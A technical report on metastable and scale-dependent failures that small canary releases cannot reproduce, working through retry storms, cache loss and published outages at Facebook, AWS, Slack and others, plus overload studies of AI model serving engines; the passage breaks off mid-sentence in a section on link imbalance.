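# Metastable and scale-dependent failures that small canary deployments cannot reproduce

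## What canary releases test and what metastable failure means

In a canary deployment, the operator of a large computer service releases a change to a small share of servers or users, compares them with the rest, and extends the release only if they do no worse. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds first. Changes need this caution. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's published guidance on running reliable services, traces a majority of the company's incidents to new software or configuration.

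Scale-dependent failures get past the canary check because they need more load, machines or participants than a small release contains. A metastable failure also persists after its cause is gone. For example, a burst of traffic or a broken machine pushes the system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the burst ends or the machine recovers, until somebody does something drastic, such as restarting it. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare, yet a surprisingly common cause of the cloud outages that make the news.

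### How a canary deployment works

Google's chapter uses the example of a small web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If the operator installs that version everywhere at once, a fifth of all requests fail until somebody finds the defect. If the new version gets only 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%). Google calls the servers with the new version the canary and the rest the control. An error rate of 1% would barely show on a chart of the whole service, so errors have to be counted separately for each version. The canary then shows an error rate of 20% and the control almost none, and the operator rolls the canary back to the previous version.

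If the two groups look alike, the release expands, usually through a staged rollout with a check before each step. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) describes a typical plan for a configuration change. Software tries the change on 20 servers, then on a full cluster of thousands. In each phase it tests conditions that engineers specified beforehand, for instance that the click-through rate on the changed servers is no more than some percentage below the rate on the others. Google advises operators to watch for the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, in the first small stage and to leave subtler measurements to the larger stages.

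Canary releases are worthwhile, and the rest of this report does not argue against them. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. This is Waze's own estimate and covers only its services.

### The two assumptions

To predict the whole service's behavior from a canary, an operator has to assume that the small share of servers with the change behaves as the whole service will once every server has it, and that the changed servers do not affect the unchanged ones.

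Operators can do a good deal to make a canary more representative. Google advises them to run it long enough, give it enough traffic, and consider the time of day, since performance defects typically appear only under heavy load and a canary run at a quiet hour would probably miss them. The canary's share of the traffic should also match its share of the servers, so that each canary server carries about the same load as it would after a full release.

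But a small canary adds little to a load that accumulates across the whole fleet, however carefully the operator picks the canary servers. Suppose that 1,000 servers each hold 10 connections to one database, which can accept 15,000, and that a new version opens 20 connections per server. With the new version on 5% of the fleet, the total rises from 10,000 to 10,500, and the canary servers and the database all stay healthy. At full release the total would be 20,000. A staged rollout would reach the limit at 50% of the fleet, which is better than releasing everywhere at once, but the 5% stage gives no warning unless someone counts the connections per server and calculates the total for the full fleet.

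It is harder to keep the canary and control separate because they commonly share databases, networks and other infrastructure, as Google points out. A bad canary can therefore harm the control too. Statisticians call this interference, where one participant's treatment affects the others. An acmqueue article on Facebook's practice gives the example of a configuration that goes to 1% of users but crashes servers that also handle other users' requests.

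Interference is especially damaging to a method that relies on comparison. Google's in-house system for judging canaries, described in acmqueue's *canary analysis* (2018), tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either group is healthy in absolute terms. If both groups degrade together, the system does not judge the canary to be worse. Google therefore tells operators to check fixed targets for the whole service as well.

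Another remedy is a bigger canary. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes how Meta went from testing configuration on one cluster of web servers to using a whole data-centre region as the canary. A region is large and self-contained enough to expose many faults that 20 servers would not. However, a bad change now affects a whole region, and the canary would still miss a fault that needs two regions to interact.

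### Goodput and the three states

Load is the rate at which work arrives, and capacity is the highest rate at which the system can complete it. Users care more about goodput, which is the rate at which the system completes useful work. A server can be fully busy and still have a goodput of zero if it finishes every answer just after the user has given up.

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) used these ideas to distinguish three states of a running service. In the stable state, load is low enough that the service recovers by itself from a temporary disturbance. In the vulnerable state, the service looks just as healthy, but a strong enough disturbance can push it into the metastable state, where goodput stays low after the disturbance has gone. They call the temporary event, such as a load spike or a loss of capacity, the trigger, and the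 feedback loop that keeps the system failing afterwards the sustaining effect. Very often the loop involves work amplification, extra work that the system creates for itself when requests fail, for example by retrying them.

Charapko (2024), one of the paper's co-authors, illustrates the vulnerable state in slides with a hypothetical service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750, leaving a quarter of its capacity spare. Suppose a failing request takes twice as much work as a successful one. If a trigger makes most requests fail, 750 requests a second become 1,500 requests' worth of work. That is more than the service can handle, so requests keep failing and the work stays at 1,500 even if the trigger goes away.

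If capacity is *C* and failure multiplies the work by *k*, the service can recover from a complete failure without intervention only while the load *L* satisfies *kL* < *C*, or *L* < *C*/*k*. Here that limit is 500 requests a second. Bronson and colleagues call 1,000 the advertised capacity, the highest load the service can serve while nothing goes wrong, and 500 the hidden capacity, the highest load at which it still recovers by itself once a trigger ends. The formula is crude because real amplification depends on how many requests fail and for how long, and at 750 requests a second a brief enough trigger may pass without harm. To stay in the stable state, the operator would have to leave half the machines idle on an ordinary day, so running in the vulnerable state is a normal way to save money and need not be negligence.

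A release can also lower the hidden capacity without changing the advertised capacity. Suppose the old version multiplied work by 1.2 under failure and the new one multiplies it by 2. The hidden capacity falls from about 833 to 500, so a service with a load of 750 moves from the stable state to the vulnerable one. As long as no requests fail, no work is amplified, and the canary's error rate and response times match the control's. The comparison is correct for normal operation, but it doesn't test how the new version behaves under failure.

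Bronson and colleagues claim that the feedback often gets stronger as a system grows, so tests on a small installation give little confidence about a large one. They argue from years of operating large systems rather than from a controlled experiment. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues report in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that Bronson's examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. The claim about scale is therefore a practitioner's generalisation, and it allows for exceptions. The wider pattern has firmer support, because Huang and colleagues gathered a broader set of cases from the public incident reports of many organisations, large and small.

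This pattern also occurs outside computing. Marc Brooker (2021), an engineer who welcomed the paper on his blog, complained that it overstated its novelty because control engineering, health care and operations research had long known similar problems. He seems right about the history, but the paper is still useful because it separates the trigger from the sustaining effect. That distinction helps because it is tempting to blame an outage on whichever event came first.

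### A test for metastability

Describing a metastable failure as a bad state, a trigger and a loop helps explain an outage afterwards, but *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this description is too vague to help find such failures in a given system. The paper bases its definition on a thought experiment in which two copies of the system, one fresh and one that has just been through the trigger, receive the same input from then on. If some input would make their outputs keep differing forever, the trigger has left the second copy in a metastable state. The state is *weakly* metastable if some later input could undo it, and *strongly* metastable if none could, in which case even turning away every user for a long time would not fix the system.

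They also prove, within their model, that metastability requires a feedback cycle. Without a cycle, the output depends only on the last *k* inputs, for some fixed *k*, so after *k* steps of identical input the two copies must agree and the trigger no longer has any effect. But a cycle doesn't guarantee metastability, so finding one in a design is only a reason to investigate further. The length of an ordinary queue, for example, depends on its own earlier length, yet the queue drains normally when arrivals slow down.

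In a later paper, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, the same group (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work treats metastability as self-sustaining overload and so misses failures with other symptoms. Their main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active and monitored a periodic signal, called a heartbeat, from each one. When some servers crashed, the rest had more work and began to miss heartbeats. The manager treated the unresponsive servers as dead, put them to sleep and woke others. Servers went to sleep immediately but took time to wake, so the remaining servers had even more work and missed more heartbeats. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed servers had recovered.

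Each part acted sensibly, since the manager replaced servers that seemed dead and the servers worked through their load. But each component's attempt to stabilise itself destabilised the next one. The paper calls this kind of cycle a metastable *fault*, and uses *failure* for what happens when the timing lets the destabilising effects outweigh the stabilising ones. The distinction is useful because an engineer can sometimes prevent the failure by changing the timing, without removing the cycle. The group designed a manager that delays every sleep command by more than the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout, and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that it restores the minimum number of servers after any temporary period of crashes.

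### Scale-dependent, metastable, both or neither

Whether a failure depends on scale is independent of whether it is metastable, meaning that it continues after its cause is gone. A lift that carries ten people but won't move with fourteen has a scale-dependent failure that is not metastable, because it works again when four people step out. The howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker is metastable but needs only one of each. A cough can set it off, and it continues until someone turns down the volume or moves the microphone. A traffic jam on a busy motorway can be both scale-dependent and metastable. One driver brakes, the driver behind brakes harder, and the jam remains long after the first driver has left, whereas the same tap on the brakes does nothing on an empty road. A wrong telephone number on a poster is neither, since it fails for the first caller and stops failing as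 soon as someone corrects it.

Canaries are good at catching faults that appear even at small scale. Software also has many faults that appear only at large scale, and *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2026) examines 444 of them from 10 widely distributed systems. In one example, a program works correctly when an operator retires a few servers but runs out of memory when the operator retires many at once. The study describes a threshold in this case but no feedback loop. These faults are hard to find because they stay hidden in small tests, and a large deployment is expensive to arrange before release.

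Rolling back a release may not end a metastable failure. If the release was only the trigger, the sustaining effect continues without it. An operator who sees no improvement after a rollback may conclude that the release didn't cause the failure and start looking elsewhere.

Four questions help to tell these cases apart in a real outage:

1. What quantity had to grow?
2. What did the small release or test show?
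3. What kept the failure going?
4. What ended it?

The quantity may be load, but it could equally be the number of servers, connections or users, and a canary that matches production in one of these can fall far short in another. The answer to the second question may be that no small test was run, in which case the outage is weak evidence about what canaries miss. The third and fourth questions belong together because how an outage ended is often the best evidence about its mechanism. If the service recovered as soon as the trigger ended, it was not in a metastable state, however bad the outage. If it needed a restart or a deliberate cut in traffic, a feedback loop is the likely explanation, though the slow repair of broken parts can look much the same from outside.

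## Retry storms: how a small canary stays below the threshold

In a retry storm, clients repeat requests that have failed, and the repeats keep the system too busy to answer. This happened on the Internet in October 1986, when the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) blamed the sending computers' software, particularly its timers. A sender repeats any packet that isn't acknowledged within a set time. The standard timer waited twice the average round-trip time, which according to Jacobson was long enough only when the network ran at up to 30% of its capacity. Above that, delays varied so much that senders repeated packets that were only late, and the copies caused further delays. In one of his traces, a connection used only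 35% of its available bandwidth and wasted the rest on repeats, sending some of the data five times.

The same software worked well on a quiet network, so a test at low load would have passed. The lasting fix was to change the senders. Jacobson's versions set their timers using the variation in delay as well as the average, waited exponentially longer between retransmissions, and halved the amount of data in transit whenever a packet went missing.

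### One retry and a ten-second fault

In a modern example from Bronson and colleagues, a web application sends 280 queries a second to a database that can handle 300, and it retries each failed query once. A network fault disconnects them for ten seconds. When the connection returns, the database receives the delayed queries and their retries on top of the usual 280 a second. It answers too late, so the application times out and sends each query again. The load settles at 560 queries a second and stays there long after the network has recovered.

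Even without retries, the database had little spare capacity for recovery. Ten seconds of queries make a backlog of 2,800, which would take 140 seconds to clear at the spare 20 queries a second. Most applications time out much sooner than that. Once retries are overloading the database, the operator has to stop them or cut new queries below 150 a second, which means turning away almost half the users.

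### What a canary would show

Suppose the old version of the application never retries a failed query, and the canary, which receives a share *p* of requests, retries up to *r* times. The following arithmetic uses Bronson and colleagues' numbers but does not come from their paper. While every query fails, the database receives 280(1 − *p*) queries a second from the old version and 280*p*(1 + *r*) from the canary, for a total of 280(1 + *pr*). The overload sustains itself once this total reaches 300, so *pr* has to reach 20/280, or about 0.071. The canary would therefore need about 7.1% of requests to sustain the overload with one retry, or about 2.4% with three.

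| Share of requests with the new policy | Queries per second while all fail, up to 1 retry | Queries per second while all fail, up to 3 retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 283 | 288 |
| 5% | 294 | 322 |
| 10% | 308 | 364 |
| 50% | 420 | 700 |
| 100% | 560 | 1,120 |

A 1% canary therefore cannot show the failure, even if the network fault occurs during the test. The database clears its backlog a little more slowly than it would have before, and then recovers.

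Without a fault, the database receives 280 queries a second whether the release has reached 1% of requests or all of them, so a staged rollout would pass its checks at every stage. The failure would come with the next network fault, perhaps weeks later, when few people would connect it with the release.

The canary might even make the change look like an improvement. The Amazon Builders' Library guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. If only 1% of requests can be retried, they succeed more often than the others after a temporary error, with almost no effect on the rest. The operator sees a lower error rate in the canary and widens the release.

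If a fault occurs, a 5% canary with three retries is large enough to cause the lasting overload. But because of the interference problem, comparing the canary with the control could miss it: they share a database, so both would fail. To detect the failure, the operator would need to measure the whole service against a fixed target.

These figures assume that every query fails during the overload and uses up its retries, that a retry takes the database as much work as a first attempt, that the database can still handle 300 queries a second when overloaded, and that users keep sending new queries at the same rate. In real systems, the threshold is higher if some answers still arrive in time, because the application then retries less, and lower if users reload the page or the database slows down under load. The threshold also changes with traffic over the day. At 200 queries a second, a policy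 of one retry would have to reach half of all requests before the overload could last, and below 150 even a full release would be safe. I would not put much weight on the 7.1% figure, but in other systems too, the threshold depends on the spare capacity divided by the number of retries.

The failure can happen in a small system, though. Suppose the operator gives the canary 5% of the requests and a separate database with 5% of the capacity. This slice receives 14 queries a second and can handle 15. A ten-second fault followed by retries raises its load to 28, which exceeds 15 by the same proportion as 560 exceeds 300. In general, a slice with a fraction *p* of the requests and capacity receives 280*p*(1 + *r*) queries a second and can handle 300*p*, so *p* cancels out. An ordinary canary survives because it can use the spare capacity of the database it shares with the rest of the service.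 Isolating it removes that protection, but someone still has to cause the fault, because without one the slice is as healthy as the full service. Splitting off a twentieth of a real database may also be difficult or expensive.

Rolling back would help in this example because the load would return to 280 without retries, and the database would slowly clear its backlog. If the old version had already retried once and the release had only caused the ten-second fault, the load would stay at 560 after a rollback.

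Canaries do catch some timeout faults, because these show up on the first server. The Amazon engineer describes one in a system that timed out calls after about 20 milliseconds. A few calls timed out just after each deployment because every newly started server had to set up a secure connection within that limit.

### The limit as a theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the limit. Let *w*<sub>L</sub> be the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *w*<sub>C</sub> the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. They define

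stable capacity = normal capacity / (*w*<sub>L</sub> × *w*<sub>C</sub>)

and show that a system whose normal load is below its stable capacity never has a metastable failure. The proof takes a few lines. After the trigger has gone, the load is at most *w*<sub>L</sub> times the normal load, and the capacity is at least the normal capacity divided by *w*<sub>C</sub>. If the normal load is below the stable capacity, the load is smaller than the capacity even in this worst case, so the system catches up.

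This is the hidden capacity from before, with a second factor for systems that lose capacity under stress. In the database example, capacity stays constant, so *w*<sub>C</sub> is 1, and with a canary *w*<sub>L</sub> is 1 + *pr*. A 1% canary with one retry lowers the stable capacity from 300 to about 297, still above the load of 280, while the full release lowers it to 150.

The retry policy sets *w*<sub>L</sub> directly. As Huang and colleagues point out, allowing at most two retries multiplies the work by no more than three, while allowing unlimited retries leaves no stable region. Retries in different layers of a system also multiply each other. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a customer's request that passes through five layers of services to a database. If each layer makes three attempts, a failing database receives 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times its normal load. A database that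 can handle 300 queries a second would then have a stable capacity of little more than one query a second. An engineer who reviews or canaries one service at a time sees only a factor of three. Amazon usually retries in only one layer, at least for operations that use few resources.

Huang and colleagues prove that a system loaded above its stable capacity still recovers if the amplification, which builds up over time, stays smaller than normal capacity divided by normal load. For the database, that ratio is 300/280, so it can tolerate a load increase of only about 7%. Recovery therefore depends on how long the fault lasts. In one of their laboratory reproductions, a database recovered from a nine-second slowdown but not from a ten-second one. An operator who ends the trigger quickly may never learn how close the system came to a lasting failure.

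### How often retries are to blame

Huang and colleagues surveyed hundreds of public incident reports, looking for a temporary trigger, a process that amplified it, and typical cures such as load shedding, which means deliberately turning away part of the work. They count 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Their table of public reports lists 21, and the other is presumably a Twitter failure that they describe from inside the company.

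The survey attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures it found. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest, at IBM in 2021, lasted over three days. Operators shed load in more than half of the cases. In others they restarted servers, added capacity or changed a policy.

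One of these outages comes close to the case of a canary that passes because there is too little load. On the Friday before a long holiday weekend in July 2021, engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rushed out code with a bug that made some background tasks use more processor time. Traffic was lower than usual, and Huang and colleagues think this may have kept the deployment checks from detecting the lost capacity. When people came back to work, requests began to time out and retries added to the load. The outage lasted almost eight hours, until engineers had moved load elsewhere, corrected the bug and changed a policy. A larger canary over the same weekend might not have helped, since traffic would still have been low.

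After a retry storm in April 2013, engineers at the music service Spotify added detailed logging to the code that handles failed requests, to understand the cause. When load spiked in June, the logging made each retry take more work, which strengthened the feedback and worsened the overload. On a healthy day that code would hardly have run, so a canary would have shown little effect from the logging.

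At AWS, the response to one outage may have contributed to another. In June 2014, a power loss led the storage servers of SimpleDB, a database service, to overload a locking service they had to contact to stay in the system. The servers retried several times and then withdrew. The engineers concluded that servers should keep retrying, which removes the limit on how much retries can amplify load. In September 2015, the storage nodes of another AWS database, DynamoDB, kept retrying a request for membership data and overloaded the system that supplied it. Engineers had to pause some operations and add capacity. Huang and colleagues call the second incident similar to the first, but their account doesn't establish that the earlier decision caused it.

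The survey is good evidence that retry storms happen at many organisations, but weaker evidence of how often they happen. Organisations publish reports mainly about severe failures, and the reports vary in detail. Huang and colleagues say they relied on their best judgement, and they mark several cases as only plausible. They also treated load shedding as a sign of metastability when choosing cases, which must partly explain how often it appears among the cures. One entry isn't a metastable failure. A Cassandra database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity failed for about ten minutes in 2020 and recovered as soon as the trigger ended, which supports the theorem about low load. The survey also doesn't count how many of the faulty releases had passed a canary, so it doesn't show how often canaries miss such failures.

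### Backoff and jitter

The simplest protection is to limit the number of retries. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises setting a maximum number or a maximum time, so that backlogs do not lead to metastable failures. However, the database example allows only one retry and still fails. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that finite retries do not eliminate metastability.

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested it in a model of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. When clients repeated each unanswered request every four steps, a large enough surge left a backlog that grew without end. According to the paper, switching to exponential backoff eliminates the failure. In 1988, Jacobson was sure that no other way of spacing retransmissions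 would work, but he conceded in a footnote that even exponential backoff cannot in theory guarantee stability with an infinite number of users, though it was "good enough" in practice.

Backoff delays retries, which helps only if the system recovers in the meantime. If the application in the database example waits 30 seconds before its single retry, 280 new queries still arrive every second during the overload, and each is still retried once, so after 30 seconds the load is again 560 queries per second. When many retries are allowed, designers usually cap the wait because it would otherwise become very long. The Amazon guide warns that all the clients then end up retrying constantly at the rate set by the cap, and recommends also limiting the number of retries.

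A second difficulty is that clients that fail together also retry together. If the 2,800 queries from the ten-second fault all wait exactly 30 seconds, they come back as a ten-second surge that doubles the load again. Jitter, a random addition to each waiting time, spreads the retries out but doesn't reduce the total amount of work. To fit 2,800 retries into the database's spare capacity of 20 queries a second, the application would have to spread them over at least 140 seconds, and many users won't wait that long.

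*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that use several AI model providers, describes synchronised retries by AI agents. A provider fails, many agents retry at the same fixed interval, and the repeated waves keep exceeding the provider's rate limit. The evidence is a stress test and a simulation in which 100 simultaneous requests meet a limit of 15 a minute. It shows how the failure would work, but not how often it occurs. The catalogue recommends backoff with jitter and a circuit breaker that temporarily stops calls. At 15 a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes however well the agents spread them, so jitter of a second or two would make little difference.

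### Budgets and priority

A retry budget limits retries as a share of traffic. In an example from slides published by USENIX (2018), a computing association, only 10% of outgoing requests may be retries. The load can then grow by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however many requests fail. This is much better than a factor of two or four, but the database could still be overloaded, because its load could rise from 280 to about 311 and it can handle only 300. To keep the system stable, the budget has to be smaller than the share of capacity held in reserve, so a 10% budget is safe only where the operator keeps more than 10% of capacity spare.

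AWS builds a related limit into the software that customers use to call its services. Each client has its own store of tokens, and AWS's *Retry behavior* explains that every retry takes tokens out and every success puts some back. Clients can therefore retry after an occasional error but run short of tokens when nearly everything fails. However, the stores will generally be full after a healthy period, so a large number of clients can still send a large burst of retries before the limit takes effect. The burst grows with the number of clients, so a canary with few clients would show little of it.

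The Amazon engineer prefers this to a circuit breaker, which cuts off all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. He thinks a circuit breaker adds a separate mode of operation that is hard to test and can slow recovery.

Servers can also protect themselves by refusing retries, if refusing takes little work. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter on running large services, points out that refusing a very simple request, such as a lookup in memory, takes almost as much work as answering it. An overloaded server may then spend most of its time on refusals. In that case, the remedy is for the client to limit the requests it sends.

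Another approach is to let the server answer first attempts before retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that this worked better than backoff in their model, because it can eliminate the metastable failure without making clients wait longer. Much of the server's wasted work in the model is acknowledging retries of requests it has already served, and separate queues stop this work from crowding out new requests. But the server must recognise retries, and a user who reloads a page sends what looks like a new request. Priority also does little for users affected by the original fault. In the database example, 20 queries a second are left over for retries, so the last of the 2,800 would wait more than two minutes. If first attempts alone exceed capacity, the service will stay overloaded however it handles retries.

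### Retries to an AI model

The clearest evidence that these loops affect AI services comes from a laboratory test in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). The researchers overloaded vLLM, a program that runs language models and serves their answers, on a single graphics processor. Calls with prompts of about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) arrived at 60% of vLLM's capacity. The researchers raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. A simulated client gave up on each attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

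Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge, but with retries on, no call that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge succeeded. Each call led to four attempts, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. The engine kept completing work at 95% to 98% of its capacity, but nearly all of it was for clients that had stopped waiting, so its goodput was close to zero. Two other models failed in the same way.

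In Zhang and Wang's tests, telling the engine when a client gave up, so that it could drop the work, did not restore service in any run with retries and no other control. On the main model, only 13% to 15% of the calls after the surge got an answer, mostly after the test had stopped sending new calls. The queue had grown to about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up. The engine would start processing the long prompt and then receive the cancellation, and the same call would rejoin the back of the queue. In the traced runs with the engine's default settings, about 84% to 85% of the prompt work went to attempts that the engine later aborted. One of the engine's counters missed much of this work because it counts a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears, so an operator watching that counter would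 have underestimated the load.

A retry budget of 10% restored service on all three models. Unlike the database, the engine had 40% of its capacity to spare, so it could absorb the extra 10%. But the budget did not help the calls that had arrived during the surge. On the main model, only about half of them got an answer, the same as with no control. Zhang and Wang got better results by connecting each retry to the attempt that was still running. Every call then received an answer, though some came late. This works only if the engine keeps the attempt running until the retry arrives and each retry carries an identifier that links it to the original call. In their test, OpenAI's standard client software did not supply this identifier by default.

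Only a large surge caused a lasting overload. All three models recovered despite the retries after a surge to 1.5 times capacity, and two of the three recovered after a surge to twice capacity. Zhang and Wang relate this to the backlog, which took about 54 seconds to clear after the smallest surge and 182 seconds after the largest, compared with the client's limit of 120 seconds. With a longer limit, the backlog would have to be longer before the loop could start. The database calculation also applies to this engine. If only a share *p* of calls could retry three times, the load during a complete failure would be 0.6(1 + 3*p*) times capacity. The overload would last only if *p* were at least about 22%, so a canary of 1%, or even 10%, on a shared engine would have passed.

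The test used artificial prompts, one engine and a client stricter than the usual default, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show that a commercial AI service has failed this way. Controlling retries also would not deal with every lasting overload in such systems. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) subjected an engine serving AI agents to a ten-minute surge and found that its goodput over the next hour was about 88% lower than without the surge. Retries played no part in the loop they identified. Slow answers kept the agents' sessions open longer, the open sessions needed more stored context than the engine's cache could hold, and the engine had to recompute what it had lost, which slowed the answers further. When the researchers ended the sessions left over from a similar burst, service recovered within two minutes.

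## Cache loss and link imbalance at Facebook

A service can overload its database without any retries if it loses a cache, a store of recent answers in fast memory. In an example from Bronson and colleagues, a web application finds 90% of the items it needs in a cache. Only 10% of requests, the misses, reach the database, so a database that can handle 300 queries a second supports 3,000 requests a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

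### Why the cache stays empty

This is a look-aside cache, so after a miss the application itself queries the database and copies the answer into the cache. It also stops waiting for slow queries and discards their answers. The overloaded database still answers 300 queries a second, but too late, so the answers never reach the cache and the next 3,000 requests miss as well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues explain that the database answers queries in order of arrival while its queue grows, so once one query has waited too long, all later ones will too.

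A read-through cache queries the database itself and keeps the answer even if the user has stopped waiting. If 90,000 items account for 90% of requests, the cache could reload them in five minutes at best, at 300 answers a second, and the load on the database would fall as it did. Recovery would take longer if many queries asked for the same missing item, and might fail if the database slowed down badly under load. To give a look-aside cache a similar advantage, Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the web server pick some database queries at random and never time them out, so that some answers always reach the cache.

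Huang and colleagues reproduced the failure with a database of 34.6 million entries and memcached, a widely used cache program. They deleted the most popular items from the cache and observed the system for an hour. At low request rates, it recovered even from losing the whole cache, but at higher rates a smaller loss kept it overloaded. Raising the request time limit from one second to two let the system survive larger losses, but it took longer to detect failed requests. They note that such a cache should refill eventually if any answers get through, so "metastable" here means that the system had not recovered after an hour.

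In September 2010, a stronger feedback loop kept many people from reaching Facebook for about two and a half hours. Facebook (2010) explained that engineers had changed the stored copy of a configuration value, and every client (any program that read the value) treated the new one as invalid. The clients all tried to fetch a replacement, sending hundreds of thousands of queries a second to a group of databases. When a query failed, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the item from the cache. The deletions caused more queries, which continued after engineers had fixed the original problem. To stop them, the engineers had to turn off the site and then let people back slowly.

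Facebook's account mentions no trial on a small share of clients. A trial might have exposed the invalid value, but so few clients would probably not have overloaded the databases.

### How a successful canary can lower hidden capacity

A canary test can correctly show that a change to a cache is an improvement, even though the change later makes the service more fragile. Suppose a service receives 30,000 requests a second and finds 90% of the items in its cache. Its 12 database servers receive 3,000 queries a second and can handle 3,600. Engineers write a better eviction policy, the rule for what a full cache discards, and try it on a canary. The hit rate rises to 95%, pages load faster and the canary sends half as many queries to the databases. All the measurements improve, so the operator releases the policy everywhere. Some months later, somebody notices that the database servers are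 less than half busy and removes six of them to save money.

| | Old policy, 12 database servers | New policy, 12 database servers | New policy, 6 database servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries per second, normally | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Database queries per second after losing one of 50 cache servers | 3,540 | 2,070 | 2,070 |
| Queries per second the databases can handle | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
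| Advertised capacity, in requests per second | 36,000 | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| Hidden capacity after losing the whole cache, in requests per second | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

The new policy makes the service safer until the operator removes the servers. After that, the databases are as busy as they were at the start and the advertised capacity is the same, but the hidden capacity has halved, because every request needs a query when the cache is empty. At the start, the service could lose one of its 50 cache servers without overloading the databases. Now the same loss overloads them, and queries begin to time out.

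Removing the database servers one at a time would not reveal this, because with a full cache the remaining servers can handle 1,500 queries a second at every step. The operator would have to empty part of the cache during the test to reveal it. The problem also arises if traffic doubles while all 12 servers stay. The load then rises from about eight times the hidden capacity to nearly 17 times again.

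Huang and colleagues' experiment supports the view that systems become vulnerable because they lose spare capacity, not because their hit rate is higher. At the same request rate, their system tolerated larger cache losses with a hit rate of about 95% than with one of about 80%. But the higher hit rate also let the system serve far more requests, and at that hit rate it was vulnerable over a much wider range of loads. They raised the hit rate by making a few items more popular, which also makes a cache easier to refill, so raising it with a better eviction policy may not improve tolerance of cache losses as much.

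Tests on AI models give an example of the gap between the two capacities. An AI agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step, so the engine running the model caches its work on the earlier text. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) estimated that one server could handle about 0.05 new agent sessions a second with a full cache, but only about 0.013 when every step missed the cache. They ran the server at 0.035 sessions a second in 12 pairs of 90-minute runs. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions, and one also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end, with a hit rate of about 10% instead of 95%. In two pairs both runs degraded, so an ordinary fluctuation in traffic was sometimes enough to cause this.

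With the cache turned off and the load reduced to about 80% of what the server could then handle, the backlog from a burst shrank again. The server could do much less work without its cache, but it had no second, degraded state to enter.

An operator could easily think such a server had capacity to spare. In the similar tests by Lu and colleagues, the engine was processing prompts at only a twelfth of its maximum rate before the surge that left it degraded. It appeared to have ample headroom, judging by its utilisation, queue length and memory use.

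### Slack's third step

Slack, the workplace messaging service, had a cache failure during a staged rollout. *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) reports that engineers were upgrading Consul, a program that tracks which servers are available, on 25% of the fleet at a time. The first two steps, both in one week, caused no incidents. During the third, on 22 February 2022, traffic reached its daily peak and many users could no longer connect.

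The upgrade restarted Consul on one machine after another. Whenever Consul restarted on a cache server, the server briefly dropped off the list, and a control program called Mcrib replaced it with an empty spare, so the hit rate fell. One common query, which listed the members of a user's group conversations, then took much more work, because if even one conversation was missing from the cache, the application had to query every section of a large database. If 10% of conversations were missing, for example, a user with 20 conversations would have an 88% chance of needing the full query. Most of these queries timed out, so the cache could not refill.

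Engineers paused the restarts early on, before suspecting that they were involved, but this made no difference. They had to limit how many users could start a new session and rewrite the query to fetch only the missing data. They first relaxed the limit too much and failures rose again, so they continued in smaller steps.

This outage required heavy traffic as well as empty cache servers, so two successful steps were poor evidence that a third would be safe at the daily peak. Mcrib had replaced a slower system that did not scale well. Because it detected missing cache servers faster, it also swapped in empty ones faster. Nolan considers Mcrib a better program that made the whole system less safe. She does not say in her account how Slack tested it before release.

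Some services are vulnerable to much smaller cache losses. Luu and Yue report that at Twitter, restarting a single cache server used to reduce the success rate of outside requests to the site to perhaps 95% at best.

### How traffic gathers on a slow cable

Cache misses also played a part in Bronson and colleagues' other Facebook case, link imbalance, but there the overload was in the network. Bronson described it in 2014 in Facebook's *Solving the Mystery of Link Imbalance*. Facebook joined its network switches with bundles of cables. For each connection, a switch picked a cable by applying a formula, called a hash, to the addresses and port numbers at both ends. The result is effectively random, so with many connections the traffic should have spread evenly. Sometimes, however, most of the active connections were on one cable, which became overloaded and dropped data while the others were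 nearly idle.

The connections ran between Facebook's MySQL databases and TAO, the cache for its data about people and how they are connected. The loop worked as follows:

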